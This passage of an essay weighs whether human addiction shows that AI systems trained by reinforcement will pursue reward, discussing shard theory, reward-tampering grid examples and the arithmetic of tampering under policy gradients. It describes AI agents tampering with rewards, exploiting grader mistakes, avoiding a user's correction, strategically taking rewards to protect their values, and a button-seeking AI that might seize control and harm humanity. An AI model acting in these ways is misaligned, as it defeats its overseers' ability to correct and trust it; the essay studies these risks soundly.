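A large reward could also make a shard active in more situations. Suppose someone takes cocaine in a friend's kitchen on a Saturday, while bored, with music playing and the powder in front of them. The reward strengthens the link from each of these five things to the decision to take the drug by a tenth of the reward's size, and the person takes it when the links from whichever things are present add up to at least 0.5. A reward of 1 raises each link from 0 to 0.1, so the person would take the drug again only if all five were present. A reward of 10 raises each link to 1, so any one of the five would be enough, including boredom, which can occur anywhere.

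Pope describes another way for a shard to grow. Things that regularly come before a reward become reinforcing themselves. If a trainer makes a sound before each treat, the dog eventually finds the sound rewarding. Similarly, a text message from a dealer could come to reinforce whatever the user did to get it.

On this account, an addicted person wants cocaine as the baby wants juice, but more strongly and in more situations. The explanation doesn't involve wanting reward itself. Critics can object that such explanations are too easy to produce. Heroin use can be explained by a heroin-shard, and playing slot machines all night by a gambling-shard. Even pressing a button wired to one's own brain all day could be explained by a button-shard. If any strong seeking can be attributed to a shard for its object, addiction can neither confirm nor refute the theory.

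Shard theory does rule out some things, because shards depend on context. One defender cites experiments in which an authoritative man in a lab coat got people to obey cruel orders. The defender explains that people had learned to defer in similar situations, and says that it would be strong evidence against the theory if people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. The theory also implies that drug users should crave most in the places and moods in which they used to take the drug, and should do better when they leave those places. The power of drug cues fits this, and so, with some reservations, does the recovery of soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam.

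But Turner's claim that a cocaine-shard is active in an unusually wide range of situations weakens these tests. If someone craves cocaine in a place that has nothing to do with it, a defender can say that the shard is active there too. To make the claim testable, the theory would have to specify how this range depends on the reward. In the kitchen example, people who had taken larger doses should crave cocaine in more varied settings, and fewer cues should be enough to set off the craving. The essays contain no such rule, and even a sympathetic reader has said he hopes others will work out the mathematics.

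Turner's own summary brings his account closer to the objection. He writes that trying cocaine strengthens decisions to use cocaine and also decisions to pursue rewarding activities. Pursuing rewarding activities is closer to wanting reward than the baby's reach for the pouch was.

Across a hundred uses of cocaine, the setting and the company change, but the powder and the rush are there nearly every time, so credit assignment should strengthen thoughts about those two the most. If the person also takes heroin and drinks heavily, the occasions have the feeling of being high in common, but not the powder. Shard theory should therefore lead us to expect that someone who uses many drugs will come to value the feeling. This fits the people who switched from OxyContin to heroin when the tablets became hard to crush. But it gives no reason to expect them to value the reward signal, which they never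 perceive.

### Cravings that change without a reward

Shard theory has more trouble explaining wants that change without any reward. Mike Robinson and Berridge's sodium-starved rats wanted the salt lever even though no reinforcement had taught them to.

Pope discussed such rats on AXRP. He thinks genes build in circuits that learn to predict a few basic sensations, including a salty taste. These circuits connect the taste with what the animal has learned about sources of salt. When the body runs short of salt, an inborn mechanism makes those sources attractive. A rat that had to discover by trial and error that salt cures a shortage might die first, so natural selection would have favored the mechanism.

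Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, said this sounded different from simple reinforcement learning. Pope did not think the difference was large. In his view, ordinary reinforcement makes an agent choose from behaviours that have scored well, and a salt-starved rat chooses from behaviours that have scored well on salt.

The exchange matters for addiction because Robinson and Berridge hold that sensitization, stress or excitement can increase the pull of a drug cue without another dose. Pope's mechanism might accommodate this, but an account of addiction would then need learned shards to explain what a person craves and something inborn to explain much of how strongly they crave it at a given moment.

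### Crossing the world for cocaine

Turner also uses his example of value iteration, which would send every learner across the world for cocaine, to make a point about people. He writes that if reward were guaranteed to become the target, a person's learning algorithm could force them to become a drug addict. The algorithm doesn't force this, because the theorem assumes a learner that tries every action, and people don't.

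A commenter on Turner's essay replied that the theorem describes real life a little better than Turner allowed. Some people travel abroad for easier access to better drugs. Some become severely addicted, perhaps because they misjudge the long-term harm or care too little about the future, and others use drugs lightly or moderately for years. Many people abstain, but a cautious person has reason to do so anyway, because drugs carry uncertain health risks and the risk of addiction and arrest.

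The last point is the most damaging, because it means that counting abstainers can't show whether people optimize for reward. Suppose a person cares only about reward and expects 100 units of it from the rest of a sober life. Cocaine would add 20 units but might destroy the other 100. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the drug is worth 20 − 10 = 10 and the person takes it. If the chance is 30 per cent, the drug is worth 20 − 30 = −10 and the person abstains, as would someone who loves dogs and fears losing that love.

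The fact that some drug users travel to get a drug doesn't support the theorem either. If people acted according to value iteration, everyone would travel for it, including those who have never tried it. The people who do travel mostly know already what they are travelling for, so they are acting on something they learned.

Incomplete exploration may protect people less than Turner suggests, since they don't explore alone. A single learner can try only a tiny fraction of possible actions, but a society tries a great many and passes on the most rewarding. One person discovers that a plant or chemical feels good and tells others, and dealers end up selling it in other countries. On Turner's account, though, hearing about a drug can't reinforce taking it, since that requires the drug itself.

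### Refusing a drug one would enjoy

Turner's explanation of why people usually don't wirehead is that their present values oppose a plan that would replace those values. The same explanation applies to drugs. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that learns as the brain does, gave a similar explanation in reply to the 2022 essay. He wrote that someone who wants lots of raspberries to get eaten shouldn't take highly addictive drugs, because they would stop caring about raspberries or anything else.

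Byrnes returned to the subject in a 2025 discussion, where another participant argued that reinforcement learners will always drift towards wireheading. Byrnes agreed that wireheading is like an addictive drug, because a learner who tries it once will want to do it again. But before the first try, the learner judges the plan using value estimates that wireheading has not yet changed. He added that nobody gets hooked on a drug just by understanding deeply how it works.

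Suppose a person who has never used cocaine gives it a learned value of 0 and gives the harm they foresee a value of −3. The plan of taking it scores −3, so they refuse. After several doses the learned value has risen to 5 while the value of the harm is still −3, so the plan scores 2 and they take it. This explains how someone can sensibly refuse a drug at twenty and be unable to leave it alone at twenty-five, without having become worse at predicting the consequences.

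The other participant offered the harder case of a mathematician who would probably refuse a drug that gave them the feeling of having proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. If so, reinforcement may not fully explain what people want. Byrnes thinks the answer depends on the drug. No one is born wanting to prove the hypothesis, but people have innate drives to satisfy their curiosity and to feel liked and admired, and a proof would satisfy both.

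Byrnes expects the mathematician to accept the pill if it promised a real experience of working out something important and winning admiration for it, assuming they would solve some other problem instead. He expects them to refuse if it only planted a false memory of the proof. They would also refuse a pill that gave the same good feeling with neither insight nor admiration, since that is more or less cocaine. If someone secretly told them the proof and let them take the credit, he thinks at least some mathematicians would accept. Byrnes argues that people want the things that came before reward in the past, such as insight and praise. His predictions are guesses about imaginary people, but they match how most people answer Nozick's question about the experience machine.

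The other participant didn't want to take cocaine either, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that his own reinforcement learning could not fully explain why. He thought evolution did most of the learning that makes people care about the real world, and that a learner with only its own rewards to go on would end up wireheading. His example was an environment where any mistake is fatal. An individual can't learn from its mistakes there, but evolution can, because other members of the species survive.

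Byrnes replied that evolution often works through reward. Falling off a cliff tends to kill, so humans evolved a fear of heights, and reinforcement then teaches each person flexible ways to avoid edges. The dispute matters for Turner's argument because if evolution gave people a separate attachment to reality, their refusal of drugs is poor evidence that agents will protect the values they learn from reward.

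A third participant asked about a captured revolutionary who lets himself be tortured to death instead of giving up a secret. If people pursue reward, he should talk. Byrnes answered that feeling admired is a real reward too, and that the prisoner does whatever seems most motivating after weighing the pain against the admiration. That answer is consistent, but it has the same weakness as the cocaine-shard explanation. One can attribute almost any sacrifice to some social reward, so the prisoner's choice is little help in deciding which theory is right.

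### When present values lose

Almost everyone who is now addicted once had friends and plans, and did not want to become an addict. If people's values lead them to avoid whatever would replace those values, they should have kept these people from taking the first dose, or at least the tenth.

Turner's explanation applies only if the person foresees the change, and many people don't. They may think that addiction happens to others, or that one weekend of use will do no harm. Most users of most drugs turn out to be right about this, which makes the mistake easier to make. People may also take the first dose because of values they already have, such as wanting to impress new friends or relieve pain.

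Turner has a further explanation, which he developed for a different case. Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious, and she has come to care about his happiness and approval. She would not agree to convert just to please him, because that would conflict with her other values. So the influences that favour pleasing Rick lead her to other reasons for going to church with him: it is respectful, it is interesting, and she can leave if she finds herself being persuaded. She goes, finds it rewarding, and eventually converts, without ever weighing the whole plan, from attending church to converting, against her other values.

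Relapse often happens through a series of steps that each have a respectable reason. A man who has given up cocaine decides to visit an old friend because it would be rude not to. He goes on a Saturday because he is busy during the week, and he brings some money in case they eat out. By midnight he is in the kitchen where he used to smoke cocaine.

Readers of Turner's essay doubted that one shard could trick another in this way. If all of a person's shards draw on the same knowledge of the world, the atheism-shard can foresee whatever the Rick-shard can, and it should object just as strongly to going to church out of respect. Turner replied that some planning probably happens outside awareness, so not every shard has access to every prediction, but he was uncertain how this works. Another commenter suggested that there is no hidden plan. Alice thinks of fragments, such as sitting close to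 Rick in church, and keeps the ones that none of her values strongly opposes, until they add up to a conversion that nobody planned. This version fits relapse better because it doesn't require a craving that can deceive the rest of the mind.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who has criticized shard theory for neglecting genes, asked why some people become addicted to fentanyl and may die of an overdose, while others do not. Pope answers such questions by saying that genes can set the strength of the reward circuits. People whose circuits respond strongly to sugar are more likely to grow up liking sweets, although no gene contains the idea of ice cream. Pope's first guess for any behavioural trait is that genes and environment each account for about half of the differences between people.

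By the same reasoning, a stronger response to cocaine would build a stronger cocaine-shard. This is plausible but can't be the whole answer, because genetically identical mice differed in whether they kept seeking the laser despite shocks.

### Junk food as weak wireheading

The commenter who mentioned drug tourism thought delicious food was an even better example of wireheading in humans. Few people try cocaine, but good food is legal, socially acceptable and everywhere. If people avoid drugs mainly because of the risks, they should take rewards freely where the risks are low, as they do with food. Another commenter wrote that fast food comes close to wireheading people's reward centres and that obesity is the first real-life example, at least in a weak sense. This commenter concluded that Turner was too optimistic.

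Turner accepted this as weak evidence for reward optimization, which raised his estimate of the chance that an AI would care a lot about reward for its own sake by "a tiny bit". He noted that many people, himself included, don't care much about delicious food, and that the vast majority don't organize their lives around it. The commenter answered that fullness limits what anyone can get from eating, and that food is only one of many pleasures. The commenter added that social acceptance and status might explain much of what the same people do with the rest of their day.

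Miller argued more broadly that billions of people spend hours a day on social media, television dramas and video games instead of doing anything that would have helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. He called humans "the world champions at wire-heading" and said a theory that predicts they will not wirehead must be wrong.

A reader who defended shard theory against Miller used "wireheading" in a narrower sense, to mean stimulating the brain with an electrode for pleasure. He wrote that millions of people have heard that a well-placed electrode could give them enormous pleasure, and that some could afford carers for decades while they enjoyed it, yet he knew of nobody who had done this for recreation. He suggested that most people form their values in childhood, when they have few opportunities to wirehead, so that by adulthood almost any situation activates some value opposed to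 it. He also acknowledged that a new source of reward that does nothing for people's reproduction often leads to disaster, as when hunter-gatherers first encountered alcohol.

The absence of recreational electrodes is fairly weak evidence, because implanting one requires brain surgery that few surgeons would agree to perform, and Portenoy's patient, who had one for pain, used it all day.

Miller and his critic judged people by different standards. If wireheading means getting reward in ways that defeat the purpose reward evolved for, then eating ice cream and watching television count, and nearly everyone wireheads. But Turner's argument relies on the fact that people don't pursue what evolution selected for. Someone who eats a lot of ice cream because they love it is acting on a learned value for ice cream, as the baby acts on its value for juice.

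Obesity is harder for Turner to explain when people don't want to eat as they do. Someone who has tried for years to lose weight may still finish a packet of crisps every night, against their present values, although the risk is well known and crisps are a much weaker stimulus than cocaine. This doesn't show that the person wants reward rather than crisps, but it does show that people often fail to protect their values, even from a threat that is easy to foresee.

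### What gets the credit for a drug's reward

Credit assignment can only strengthen what was going on in the mind, which Turner illustrates with a hypothetical kidnapping. A villain ties someone to a chair and prepares to stimulate their reward circuitry to turn them into an addict. In principle, Turner says, the victim could keep their values intact by imagining, vividly enough, that they are saving a puppy's life. The stimulation would then strengthen the thoughts about the puppy, and the victim would become a little more altruistic.

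Turner adds a case in which the deception works in the other direction. Captors blindfold a person and tell them they are about to taste a lollipop. They imitate its texture and smell and stimulate the person's taste buds electrically, then remove the apparatus and send the person home. Turner argues that the person can't have learned to value electrical stimulation of the tongue, because their brain had no information that it was happening. If they learned to like anything, it was lollipops. Turner recalls Pope saying that wireheading always makes a person more of a wireheader, and he worked out these cases while checking whether this was true. He concluded that it usually is, but that the way learning works doesn't guarantee it.

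If Turner is right, what a person learns from a drug should depend on what they think is happening. A hospital patient on a morphine drip may be thinking about the operation, the nurse and pain relief, whereas someone who buys heroin is thinking about heroin. Few patients who receive opioids for pain go on to misuse them, which is consistent with this prediction. But hospital patients also differ from heroin users in dose, how long they take the drug and how easily they could get more, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of what they are thinking.

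The Parkinson's patients who developed urges to gamble or shop provide a better test, because their tablets act for hours while they go about their day. On Turner's account, the drug reinforced whatever they were doing and thinking at the time, which seldom involved the tablet. The patients who crave L-dopa itself would be those who had noticed that the medicine changed how they felt.

Other readers pointed out that the puppy trick has limits, since the victim has to lose touch with reality at the moment the reward arrives. That might be possible for a rare, predictable event, but someone who tried it all day couldn't do anything else. Turner agrees that people probably can't manipulate their own credit assignment to this extent.

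The volunteers who worked for cocaine they could not feel raise a deeper difficulty, because credit must have reached the button without their knowing it. Credit assignment therefore depends on everything the brain registers, including much that the person isn't aware of. A heroin user who concentrated on a puppy would still register the needle, the room and the warmth spreading through their body, and those would probably get credit too.

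### Cocaine in the crib

Turner raises the objection that an AI might press the reward button early in training, while it is still trying things out, and that credit assignment would then make it more likely to press the button again. In response, he advises keeping the button away from the AI at first, as one would keep cocaine out of a crib.

The advice is a considerable concession, because his explanation of why people refuse drugs depends on the same order of events. The person must already have the values that lead them to refuse, and must understand the threat.

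But most addicted people started using their drug as teenagers or adults, when they had friends, families and ambitions, and many could already have described the consequences of addiction. Turner has to explain why their existing values did not protect them. He can point to the size of the reward, rationalization or a lack of better options, and each explanation is sometimes right, but none follows from the claim that values formed early protect themselves.

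The fourth premise is therefore false as stated. Shard theory allows reinforcement to produce people who pursue reward. Turner denies only that this is the default.

In his reply to the 2022 essay, Byrnes suggested limiting the claim to a particular class of model-based learners that includes humans, and weakening "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily" do so. He imagined a learner whose first few rewards all came from completing tasks. It might come to want the tasks, the reward, or some of each, and he thought predicting which was complicated and a little risky. Shard theory does not yet have a rule for predicting this, either for a person who tries cocaine or for one who tries juice.

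## Whether the explanation carries over to agents that can change their own reward

Shard theory can't predict how strongly a particular person will come to want cocaine, partly because nobody knows exactly how a brain assigns credit. But engineers write an artificial agent's learning rule, so they can calculate what would happen if the agent gained control of its own reward. That calculation bears on the fifth premise of the objection from addiction, that artificial agents trained by reinforcement resemble humans in the relevant respects. Even if every addicted person pursued reward itself, we could infer little from that about machines that learn differently or at different times.

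### What counts as reward tampering

An artificial agent's reward usually comes from a program, the reward function, which receives information about the world and returns a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways for an agent to interfere with its reward. It can change the program, for example by rewriting the code, overwriting the output or preventing its users from correcting it. Or it can give the program false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

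They don't count an agent that scores well only because its designers wrote a poor reward function. That agent is reward hacking, but it hasn't changed the reward process. A better reward function would stop it, but even a perfect one wouldn't help against an agent that can replace it.

Everitt and colleagues list rats with electrodes in their brains, and drugs taken for pleasure, as real cases of tampering with the reward function. They count virtual reality as a way of giving the reward function false information. Saccharin would presumably belong with virtual reality, since it tastes sweet without containing sugar.

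The running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Each diamond there earns a reward of 1 and each rock a reward of −1, but the agent can change these values by stepping on certain squares. An agent that tries to maximize reward will change the value of rocks to 1 and then push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

Whether changing the reward function looks attractive to an agent depends on which version of the function it uses to judge its plans. Suppose one diamond and one rock are within reach. Fetching only the diamond is worth 1 under either version. Changing the value of rocks and fetching both is worth 2 under the altered version, but 1 − 1 = 0 under the present one. So an agent tampers if it judges plans by the reward it will actually receive, but not if it judges them by its present reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace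 the second design to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

Even an agent that does pursue reward, then, need not behave like an addict. Schmidhuber's design formalises Turner's explanation of why people refuse drugs, which is that they judge the plan by their current values. The design can also lead an agent to protect a mistaken reward function. In one version of the grid, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks until a visit to the user corrects it. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

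Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimizes its reward. Turner denies that training usually produces such agents. Everitt and colleagues' analysis therefore shows what a reward optimizer would do. To find out whether training would produce one, we have to look at the learning rule.

### An agent that can do its task or tamper

Suppose an agent can either do its task, for a reward of 1, or tamper, for a reward of 10. It tampers with probability p, which depends on a single adjustable score θ:

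p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Under REINFORCE, the rule that trained the litter robot, each attempt changes the score by the step size times the reward times the gradient. The gradient is 1 − p when the agent has tampered and −p when it has done the task. Leaving out the step size, the average push on the score is

p × 10 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 1 × (−p) = 9p(1 − p)

The table shows this push for several values of p, and roughly how many updates would bring the chance of tampering to 50 per cent if the step size is 0.1 and every update applies the average push.

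| Chance of tampering | Average push towards tampering | Updates needed to reach 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never gets there |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 0.089 | 120 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 15 |
| 50% | 2.25 | Already there |
| 99% | 0.089 | Already past it |

An agent that never tampers is never reinforced for tampering, however large the reward would have been. Once it tampers occasionally, each increase in its chance of tampering makes the next increase faster. The effect of a single act of tampering depends on the step size. With a step size of 1, one act raises the chance from 1 per cent to 99.5 per cent, much as Turner says a first use of cocaine might transform a person. With a step size of 0.1, the chance rises only to 2.6 per cent.

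As the agent becomes nearly certain to tamper, the reward reinforces tampering less and less. In Redish's model, by contrast, the prediction error for a drug never falls below a positive minimum, so the drug's value keeps rising without limit. An agent that learned values instead of probabilities would also stop learning once it valued tampering at 10. But an agent with full control of its reward function could enter 100 the next time and 1,000 the time after, so the reward always exceeded its expectations. This would recreate the runaway learning in Redish's model, but only if the agent tried larger numbers or planned to use them.

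If the agent instead permanently changes its reward function so that every action earns 10, the average push becomes 10 × [p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p] = 0. Apart from random drift, the agent stops learning from reward and keeps roughly the policy it had when it made the change. A drug user, by contrast, has to take the drug again each time, and each dose can strengthen the decision to take the next one.

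Engineers also limit what one large reward can do. At its usual setting, PPO is designed to keep an action's probability from rising by more than about a fifth in one round of updates. At that rate, the probability of tampering would take about 22 rounds to rise from 1 to 50 per cent, whether tampering earned 10 or 10 million. The brain may have limits too, since cocaine users become less responsive to dopamine, but only after heavy use.

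### When the learning happens

The example also shows what to ask when comparing a drug user with an artificial agent that tampers with its reward.

| Question | Person who takes a drug | Agent that tampers with its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does it learn from the act? | Yes, the brain goes on learning | Only if its weights are still changing |
| What can one very large reward do? | Possibly a lot, in vulnerable people | Depends on the learning rule, and engineers often limit it |
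| Does it ever try the act? | Often, because other people offer the drug | Only if chance, planning or instruction leads it there |
| Does it know about reward beforehand? | It may know about the feeling, but seldom about the signal | A simple robot doesn't, but a language model does |
| Does success weaken it? | Usually, if use is heavy | Not by default |

Most language models in use today have fixed weights. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes objected to people describing the lying and cheating of OpenAI's model o3 as reward hacking, because their examples came from ordinary use, where the model gets no reinforcement reward. If a model with fixed weights found its old reward function and set the output to a million, its weights would stay the same, so it couldn't become addicted the way a person does.

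Fixed weights prevent a lasting addiction, but a model with fixed weights could still tamper with its reward because of something it learned during training. It could also repeat an act from earlier in the same conversation, because that act remains part of its input. The network that switches arms on the slot machine adapts in this way without any change to its weights.

If an agent keeps learning, the timing of the updates affects what it has reason to do. Suppose an agent wants raspberries but knows that it would get more reward for blueberries. Byrnes argued that it should avoid the blueberries, because eating them would teach it to want them. Someone pointed out that, according to a well-known argument about deceptive AI, the agent should instead collect the blueberries to protect its desire for raspberries.

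Byrnes answered that the two arguments assume different kinds of training. In his, the agent learns moment by moment, as a person does within a lifetime. In the other, updates come at the end of each episode and work more like evolution, keeping or discarding whole policies, so an agent that refuses reward is likely to be replaced by one that takes it. An artificial agent trained this way that cares about its future values might therefore have reason to take every reward on offer and wait for training to end, whereas a person with the same concern has reason to stay away from heroin.

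### Whether the agent ever tries it

Turner's case depends heavily on the zero in the first row of the two-action example. He imagines that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, could earn an enormous reward by performing 300 precise actions in a row. If it had an even chance of getting each action right, it would succeed about once in 10^90 attempts. Training would never favour the sequence, even though it would be by far the best policy.

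That argument works for an agent that finds things by accident. One critic thought that Agent57, a DeepMind program built to seek out novelty in Atari games, or a successor, would learn to press a distant reward button as soon as it worked out how. Everitt and colleagues argue more generally that since people can easily see how such exploits would produce reward, a future system designed to maximize reward could presumably see it too.

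Turner answered with the example of an agent in a maze that has so far received a reward of 1 for each raspberry. Somewhere in the maze is a blueberry that would give it a reward of 100. Turner argued that if the agent understands its own training, it can decide never to explore that part of the maze, and its training will then never push it towards blueberries.

A critic found this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can predict how a reward of 100 would change it can also predict the reward, and a sensible planner would go and get it. The critic was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that learns to plan in Atari games, would fetch the blueberry. Another participant defended Turner, pointing out that planners also rely on learned values, which need not match the reward. The critic replied that EfficientZero keeps correcting its learned values towards predicted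 reward, and that it couldn't learn at all if it avoided every newly discovered opportunity.

The critic is probably right about EfficientZero, whose designers built it to pursue only reward. Humans are different, and the critic accepts that they often avoid drugs on purpose. Turner's maze shows that an agent with established values could refuse a reward it foresees, but not that training will produce both the values and the foresight before the agent reaches the blueberry.

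### Small errors in every reward

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, thinks no rare discovery is necessary. If a system understands the world well, he expects training to favour a policy that aims at reward over one that aims at the task, because reward is hardly ever a perfect measure of the task, even in ordinary work.

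A version of the two-action example shows how strong this pressure might be. Suppose a human grader misjudges one task in twenty, withholding the reward from good work. A policy that does good work then gets an average reward of 0.95, while one that correctly predicts the grader's mistakes and adapts its work to them gets 1. The average push towards the second policy is 0.05p(1 − p), 180 times weaker than the push towards tampering, so raising p from 1 per cent to 50 per cent would take about 21,600 updates instead of 120.

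Other influences could outweigh such a small advantage. Byrnes mentions regularization, a set of techniques that favour some policies for reasons other than reward, and says it could result in a policy that scores slightly worse. But the advantage doesn't go away, and it would grow if the grader made mistakes more often.

Turner replied that a higher score is a reason to expect a policy to win, but that it doesn't explain how training would reach that policy. An agent learning to get through a maze has to represent walls and exits, because the right move depends on them, but it doesn't have to represent the part of the computer that stores its reward. This is a good reply if reward follows the task exactly. But if a grader makes predictable mistakes, the best-scoring move sometimes depends on the grader, and the same reasoning implies that the agent will learn to represent the grader.

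Christiano's argument also shows a limit to the comparison with drugs. A person can turn down cocaine and get on with their life. Byrnes had suggested that a learner that came to care about its task could likewise avoid situations where reward doesn't match the task. Another participant thought this plausible if the only such situation was the AI seizing control of its reward, but much less so if there were small mismatches everywhere. In that case, the agent couldn't avoid its grader's mistakes without avoiding the work. People have a similar problem with food, which they can't give up entirely as they might a drug.

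Christiano also doubts that reinforcement produces most of what people want, so he thinks human behaviour is poor evidence about systems trained on reward by gradient descent. This doubt weakens the objection from addiction as much as it weakens Turner's appeal to people who refuse drugs, because both use human behaviour as evidence about machines.

### Wireheading without caring about reward

Leo Gao, another AI researcher, agrees with Turner's headline claim but rejects the reassurance some people take from it. He starts from the fact that an agent, its sensors and its reward function are all parts of the same world. One policy might aim to do the task, while others might aim to change the reward function, put a large number in the memory register that stores the function's output, or make one particular transistor misfire. Each of these goals is about some physical thing. Gao concludes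 that a policy can't aim for reward as such, because no single thing in the machine is the reward.

But a policy that aims only to raise the number in a register will still wirehead. Turner defines a reward optimizer only by its choices, so this policy would qualify as long as the register fed into training. Gao's argument therefore makes the question of what an addict is after less important for machines. Whether heroin users want the drug, the feeling or the signal matters a great deal for understanding them, but a robot that stops working to rewrite its own memory causes its owner much the same problem whether it is after the register or reward.

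Gao says that whether an agent wireheads depends on how powerful the training algorithm is, how easy it is for a policy to wirehead, and which policies the training tends to favour. He compares the human reward circuitry to a training algorithm and the rest of the brain to the policy it trains. The circuitry is simple and can't predict that an electrode would activate it, so the rest of the brain can usually prevent this by keeping such things out of reach. Addiction happens when the rest of the brain misjudges the consequences.

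Someone replied that a training algorithm can only strengthen what a policy actually does, so the policy's current behaviour limits what training can turn it into, however clever it is. Gao thought this assumed a weak algorithm. He asked readers to imagine human reward circuitry that could plan a little and steer people towards things they didn't yet know were addictive. Drug users' reward circuitry can't do this, but an artificial agent's training might include a capable system that searched for high-scoring behaviour and made the agent try it. The probability of the agent tampering with its reward would then rise above zero, whatever the agent preferred.

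### Which agents the claim covers

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, thinks Turner's claim is about the wrong agents. He describes model-free policy-gradient learners as a narrow and largely obsolete class that includes neither humans nor language models. He says reward is the optimization target for humans and language models if they are smart and know enough.

The slot-machine network with a memory is his example of a model-free method producing a policy that tracks reward. He adds that if the network's input also included which arm was paying, it could learn to switch arms without a single loss. He compares this with evolution, which can't plan but produced people who can. A simple training algorithm can therefore produce a planner, and language models may become planners before any reinforcement learning, because they learn to imitate text by people who plan.

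Gwern's example shows that model-free training can produce reward-seeking. But the network could learn to follow reward only because it saw its past payouts while the arms kept switching. A language model in training usually doesn't see its score until an attempt is over, although it may be able to see the tests or instructions that will determine the score. Gwern writes that a model-based algorithm can also learn something that doesn't optimize reward, and that the result depends on the environment, the data and the amount of computing power. This position is closer to Turner's "not by default" than Gwern's stronger statements suggest.

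Turner has never disputed that some agents maximize reward. In a discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a reader pointed out that the search algorithm inside agents like DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo maximizes reward directly, by looking ahead through possible moves and choosing the best line it finds. The reader expected future AI to develop in this direction and thought most of the danger would come from it. Turner agreed with several of the reader's points.

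AlphaGo can't tamper with its reward, however, because it searches inside a model of Go, where no move changes what counts as winning. A search-based agent that acted in the real world could face the same choice as the agent on Everitt and colleagues' grid. It would tamper if it scored imagined futures with the altered reward function, but not if it scored them with its current one. Pursuing reward directly is therefore dangerous mainly when an agent judges plans by the altered function, and designers have some control over which function it uses.

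### An AI that wants a button pressed

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes describes how someone might deliberately create something like an addicted machine. He imagines a future AI that learns and plans as he thinks the brain does, and that gets its reward when someone presses a button on a wall. The programmers press the button a few times while the AI watches on video, then promise to press it again whenever the AI completes a job, such as writing an app or designing a better solar cell.

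He compares the button to an addictive drug and gives similar conditions for it to work. The AI must experience the button several times, not just hear about it. It must see the button pressed shortly before each reward, so that credit assignment attaches to the button. It should already understand the world well. Other sources of reward, such as curiosity, should be much weaker than the button or switched off.

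An AI whose other drives have been switched off differs from people in an important way. A reader objected that addicted people often want to stop wanting the drug, so a clever AI might come to see its desire for the button as foreign and remove it. Byrnes answered that people have this wish because many other drives compete with the drug. An AI without those drives would be more like a person with severe depression, for whom everything else had lost its appeal. If he is right, designers could, by accident or on purpose, build an AI without the resistance that helps many drug users quit.

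An AI that wants someone to press its red reward button still doesn't want reward as such. Byrnes says this desire is no more a wireheading motive than wanting to eat when hungry. Because the AI keeps learning, he expects that if it began to want other red buttons, it would find them disappointing and soon learn that only the real one matters. That correction would bring its desires closer to whatever actually produces reward. With enough knowledge of its own workings, the AI might learn to build its own button or change its reward directly, and Byrnes relies on tight security to prevent this.

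Byrnes calls the plan terrible, since a sufficiently capable AI would try to seize the button and might wipe out humanity to protect it. He presents it partly because he thinks people will be tempted to try it. He also says that it doesn't conflict with Turner's claim, because he argues that one can build an AI that wants the button pressed, and Turner denies only that an AI will inevitably want this.

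Hiding the button changes what the AI learns. Suppose the programmers pause the AI after it sends an email, score the email, and deliver the reward as the AI starts up again. The AI never sees anyone press anything, so sending a good email would itself feel satisfying. Byrnes still doesn't think this would be safe, because he expects the AI to learn to value seeming to do well, and to seek power elsewhere to get what it wants. But the contrast supports Turner's view that what an agent comes to want depends on what it notices just before the reward arrives.

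### Knowing about reward from the start

Turner's cocaine-in-the-crib advice was to keep the reward button away from an AI until it can model the effects of pressing it. A language model can do that before it has received any reward, because its pretraining text describes reinforcement learning, reward functions and wireheading. Taken literally, the advice would allow it access to the button from the start of reinforcement learning. But people who refuse drugs can do more than predict the effects. They also have values that the drug would destroy, and a model fresh from pretraining may have no settled values of that kind.

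Early knowledge of tampering also makes the model more likely to try it at all. In the two-action example, an agent that starts out tampering once in a thousand attempts needs about 1,100 updates to reach a 50% chance of tampering, while one that starts at once in a hundred needs about 120. If reading about tampering raised the starting chance from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, it would cut the number of updates needed by about nine tenths.

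As Byrnes says of drugs, though, knowledge alone doesn't create an addiction. The same pretraining text contains many accounts of addicts and of why other people refused drugs. So it might give the model a reluctance to tamper along with the idea of tampering, and we can't tell from the mathematics of learning which would have the greater effect.

### Whether tampering weakens the agent

In 2021 Nadia Mir-Montazeri, a doctor with experience on a psychiatric ward, and Jan Kirchner compared drug addicts with the single-minded AI systems that safety researchers worry about. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner described a young man, a composite of several patients, who began using heroin at about 14. He repeatedly came home in tears, persuaded his family that he had changed, and left a few days later with their money and valuables.

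They argue that he lied because he needed help from people who would refuse it if they knew his aims. An AI whose aims conflicted with its users' could be in the same position. Addicts also pursue three of the five goals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks almost any determined agent would find useful. They acquire resources, improve their methods, and protect their existing goals by spending time with other drug users. Unlike Bostrom's imagined agents, addicts don't try to make themselves more intelligent.

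Many addicts cut back for vouchers or ask for naltrexone, so treating them as single-minded exaggerates the evidence. A doctor on a psychiatric ward sees the most severe cases. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner recognize a more important difference between addicts and AIs, which is that addiction tends to damage a person's thinking and so limits how much harm they can do. Nothing limits an AI this way by default, although Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner mention the idea of giving it less computing power as its accumulated reward rises.

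Tampering could have some drawbacks for an AI. If it permanently set its reward to the maximum, it would stop learning from reward and could no longer improve at its tasks that way. Everitt and colleagues describe another drawback in a version of their grid where the agent can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. If the agent and its reward function share a camera, the pictures block part of the agent's own view, which it may need for other things. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can tape pictures to that one and still see perfectly well.

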